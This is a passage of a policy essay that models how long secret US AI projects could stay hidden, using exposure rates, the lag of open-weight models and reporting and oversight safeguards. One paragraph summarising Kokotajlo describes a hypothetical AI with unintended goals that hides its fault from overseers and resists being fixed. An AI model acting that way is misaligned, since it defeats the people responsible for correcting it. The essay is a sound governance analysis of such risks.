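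The largest error may come from not knowing how good the rival's spies are, since good spies raise several rates at once. Suppose the rates are equally likely to add up to 2.7 or 0.3 a year. The average is still 1.5, but the secret has a 40% chance of lasting one year, compared with 22% if the total were known to be 1.5, and a 28% chance of lasting two years, compared with 5%.

In that example, if the secret is still intact after a year, there is a 92% chance that the project faces the weaker spies. But this can seldom reassure a project's managers because, like the Manhattan Project's security agents, they may not know whether the secret is intact.

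### Three projects

The next table uses the method to estimate how long an American project could hide its existence from China. It compares a consolidated national effort costing more than $100 billion a year, a classified branch inside a leading AI company, and an agency team of about 500 people adapting an existing model. The rates are judgments based on what a project's spending, data centers, staff and use of its AI would reveal.

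| Signal | National effort | Classified branch | Agency team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Data centers, power and chips | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Staff | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Use | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 5.2 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Survives one year | Under 1% | 59% | 74% |
| Median | 7 weeks | 16 months | 2.3 years |

Congress could hardly fund the national effort without a public debate, so the funding alone gives it a 95% chance of exposure within a year. Its data centers get a lower rate of exposure because Chinese analysts would find the buildings but might mistake them for commercial ones. While a few officials are still planning the effort and spending hasn't started, the rates for all the signals might add up to only 0.2 per year, which gives the plan an 82% chance of staying secret for a year.

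A company's ordinary business hides the classified branch's spending and chips, so the main weakness is its people. The rate of 0.30 roughly matches the case of Bletchley Park, where the Soviet Union had a spy within two or three years. That is only one case, and a company that already employs a spy could lose the secret much sooner.

The agency team has fewer people to watch, and they all have clearances. Ross points out that arguments about people leaking secrets can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. The agency team comes closest to this, at least until it succeeds and other offices want to join.

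The rate for use may be too low. The press reported that the NSA had Mythos only 12 days after Anthropic announced the model. If the agency team's rate for use were 1.0 instead of 0.15, the median time its secret lasts would fall to seven months.

| Project | All rates three times higher | As estimated | All rates three times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| National effort | 2 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 months |
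| Classified branch | 5 months | 16 months | 4 years |
| Agency team | 9 months | 2.3 years | 7 years |

The national effort stays secret for at most about five months in every column. The estimates for the branch and the agency team overlap too much to tell reliably which would stay secret longer.

### What the public frontier leaves to hide

A capability stops being worth hiding once anyone can buy or download a model that has it. Other companies and foreign developers will keep publishing, so a government project can hide only the capabilities they haven't matched.

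Temporary, imperfect secrecy may be enough. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need nothing more to succeed. For an AI project, the time available depends on its lead over public models.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give a sense of how quickly a lead disappears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them with commercial models on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a level that a commercial model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

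The lag seems to be longer in hacking, which matters more to an intelligence agency. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The American government's testing center, CAISI, judged GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

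The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

All of these lags start from the day a commercial model went on sale, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they have it. A government project six months ahead of the public frontier might therefore have no lead over the models Anthropic or OpenAI is using internally.

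Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a way to convert a lag in months into a gap in capability. It compares models by the longest tasks they can complete with about a 50% success rate, where a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. On this scale, a lag of 4.4 months means the leading model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long, which implies that the task length models can handle doubles every 5.5 months.

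The next table shows the value of a lead on that scale and how long a project could expect to be the only one that knows about its capability. That period ends when someone exposes the capability or public models catch up, whichever comes first. Its average length is (1 − *e*^(−rate × lead)) ÷ rate.

| Lead over public models | Length of tasks it can handle | Average time alone, rates of 1.5 | Average time alone, rates of 0.15 |
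|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 times as long | 2.5 months | 2.9 months |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 4.2 months | 5.8 months |
| 12 months | 4.5 times | 6.2 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | 21 times | 7.6 months | 21 months |

Hiding the project ten times better keeps the secret about two weeks longer if the project has a three-month lead, and about 13 months longer if it has a two-year lead. Elaborate secrecy is therefore worthwhile only for a project that is far ahead, and no government is known to have such a lead.

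A short lead can still be useful. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers can download similar models. An agency with a secret model could use even a three-month lead in the same way.

A national project that took over AI companies could also lengthen its lead by stopping them from publishing or selling their models. If it had done this to every leading American developer on December 3, the best model still on the market would have been about three months behind the best one sold the day before. But ending sales would have revealed the takeover, and Chinese developers would have kept improving their models, though perhaps more slowly without American releases to learn from.

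### Guarding only the last step

Governments rarely try to hide a whole industry. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, which come from companies that operate mostly in the open. The government protects the blueprints and the engineers who turn these ordinary inputs into a stealth aircraft. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments control so much of the supply chain.

If AI is more a general-purpose technology, like electricity, than a weapon, like a bomb, a government agency can buy a general model openly and keep secret only the data, tools and instructions it adds. Aschenbrenner, who predicts a national project, gave some evidence in 2024 of how much such additions can help. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real programming work, but between 14% and 23% with software that let it work as an agent. An agency could in principle hide a gain that large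 while using the same model as everyone else.

But a startup with a few engineers can build a good version of this kind of software in months. Training the model is still the hard step for a rival to copy. Newer models can also do much more without special software than GPT-4 could. If a general model can already plan an operation or break into a network, keeping the special software secret hides little of what the model can do.

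If an agency has information that nobody else has, the last step is still worth guarding. A rival can download an equally capable model, but not the agency's intercepted messages or its list of targets.

### Sixteen questions for three projects

The next table extends the estimates to all four secrets and all four audiences. The entries are rough medians for a project that starts six months ahead of the public frontier and keeps improving. Any of them could be wrong by a factor of three. "Legislature" means the members who have not had a classified briefing.

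| Project and secret | Public | Legislature | Other developers | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three: feasibility | Up to 6 months | Up to 6 months | Up to 6 months | Up to 6 months |
| National effort: existence | 2 months | From the start | From the start | 2 months |
| National effort: level | 1 year | 1 year | 9 months | 9 months |
| Classified branch: existence | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year | 16 months |
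| Classified branch: level | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| National effort and branch: method | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Agency team: existence | 4 years | 4 years | 3 years | 2.3 years |
| Agency team: level | 5 years or more | 5 years or more | 4 years | 3 years |
| Agency team: method | 5 years or more | 5 years or more | 4 years | 3 years |

The project can hide that a capability is possible only for as long as its lead lasts, because everyone finds out once a public model reaches the same capability. It can hide how capable its best systems are for longer if it keeps moving ahead. A national effort would have trouble keeping that second secret, since Congress would want results and rivals could estimate the project's computing power.

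Other developers might find the branch's method themselves, as academics did with GCHQ's cryptography, so the method could stop being secret before anyone outside learned that the branch existed. The agency team's method stays secret longer because so much of it depends on secret data.

The public stays uninformed longer than China about the branch and the agency team, since a spy who tells Beijing doesn't tell newspapers.

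### Congress in the dark, China informed

Kokotajlo expects the same pattern from any secret AGI project. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party will find out about it whether or not the American public does, and he cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. The table relies partly on that history too, so it doesn't independently confirm his view.

He predicts that a company's leaders would tell the White House but hardly anyone else. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

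Some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they did calculations before concluding that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, with fewer calculations and more speculation. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak.

He thinks the most likely result is an AI that is more capable than people and, unknown to those in charge, has different goals from the ones its makers intended. If it also tried to stop them from noticing or fixing the fault, a single failure could be catastrophic. If the AI did turn out as intended, the small group in charge could have unprecedented power and might be tempted to keep it.

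Kokotajlo used to think openness would make rivals race harder, but he now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, while developers keep the weights secure. He proposes that once a company's models reach certain test scores, it should publish its best internal results, explain why it believes the models are safe, and let employees criticize that explanation in public. It should also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. He says he is not confident in these proposals.

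Silence may still slow competitors other than China. American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Published results would show them which research to pursue and help them raise money for it, and access to the model would let them train their own models on its answers. Nobody has measured how much time this would save them, but DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests that it could be months.

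People who favor disclosure answer that insiders and investors already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss rumors as hype. They also doubt that a larger lead makes anyone safer unless the leading developer spends the extra time on safety. Both points seem right, but they support some disclosures more than others. The public would learn a great deal from test scores and safety arguments, while competitors would learn mainly what is feasible. Giving 10,000 people access to the model would help competitors more and reveal how capable it is within days.

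### Reporting inside the project

A government could instead make sure warnings reach people with the power to act on them, without telling the public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how an American project might do this.

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability, or whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a fixed factor. Companies' own safety rules at the time set this factor at between two and six.

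For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously before a panel. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but this may be hard to prove with AI. She therefore raises the option of also protecting reports based on a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

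A civilian board of technical experts would have binding authority from Congress to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model. An internal audit team would check how the project managed its risks. Any member of the technical staff could briefly pause a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

These safeguards would deal with only part of Kokotajlo's objection. The leaders would hear bad news sooner and a board could overrule them, but nearly everyone involved would still work for the project or the executive branch, and most of Congress would know no more than before.

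Adding overseers would reduce secrecy only slightly, though. Suppose the agency team of 500 added 50 board members, auditors and other overseers, each as likely as anyone else on the team to reveal the secret. Its staff rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.11, and the median time before China found out would fall by less than a month.
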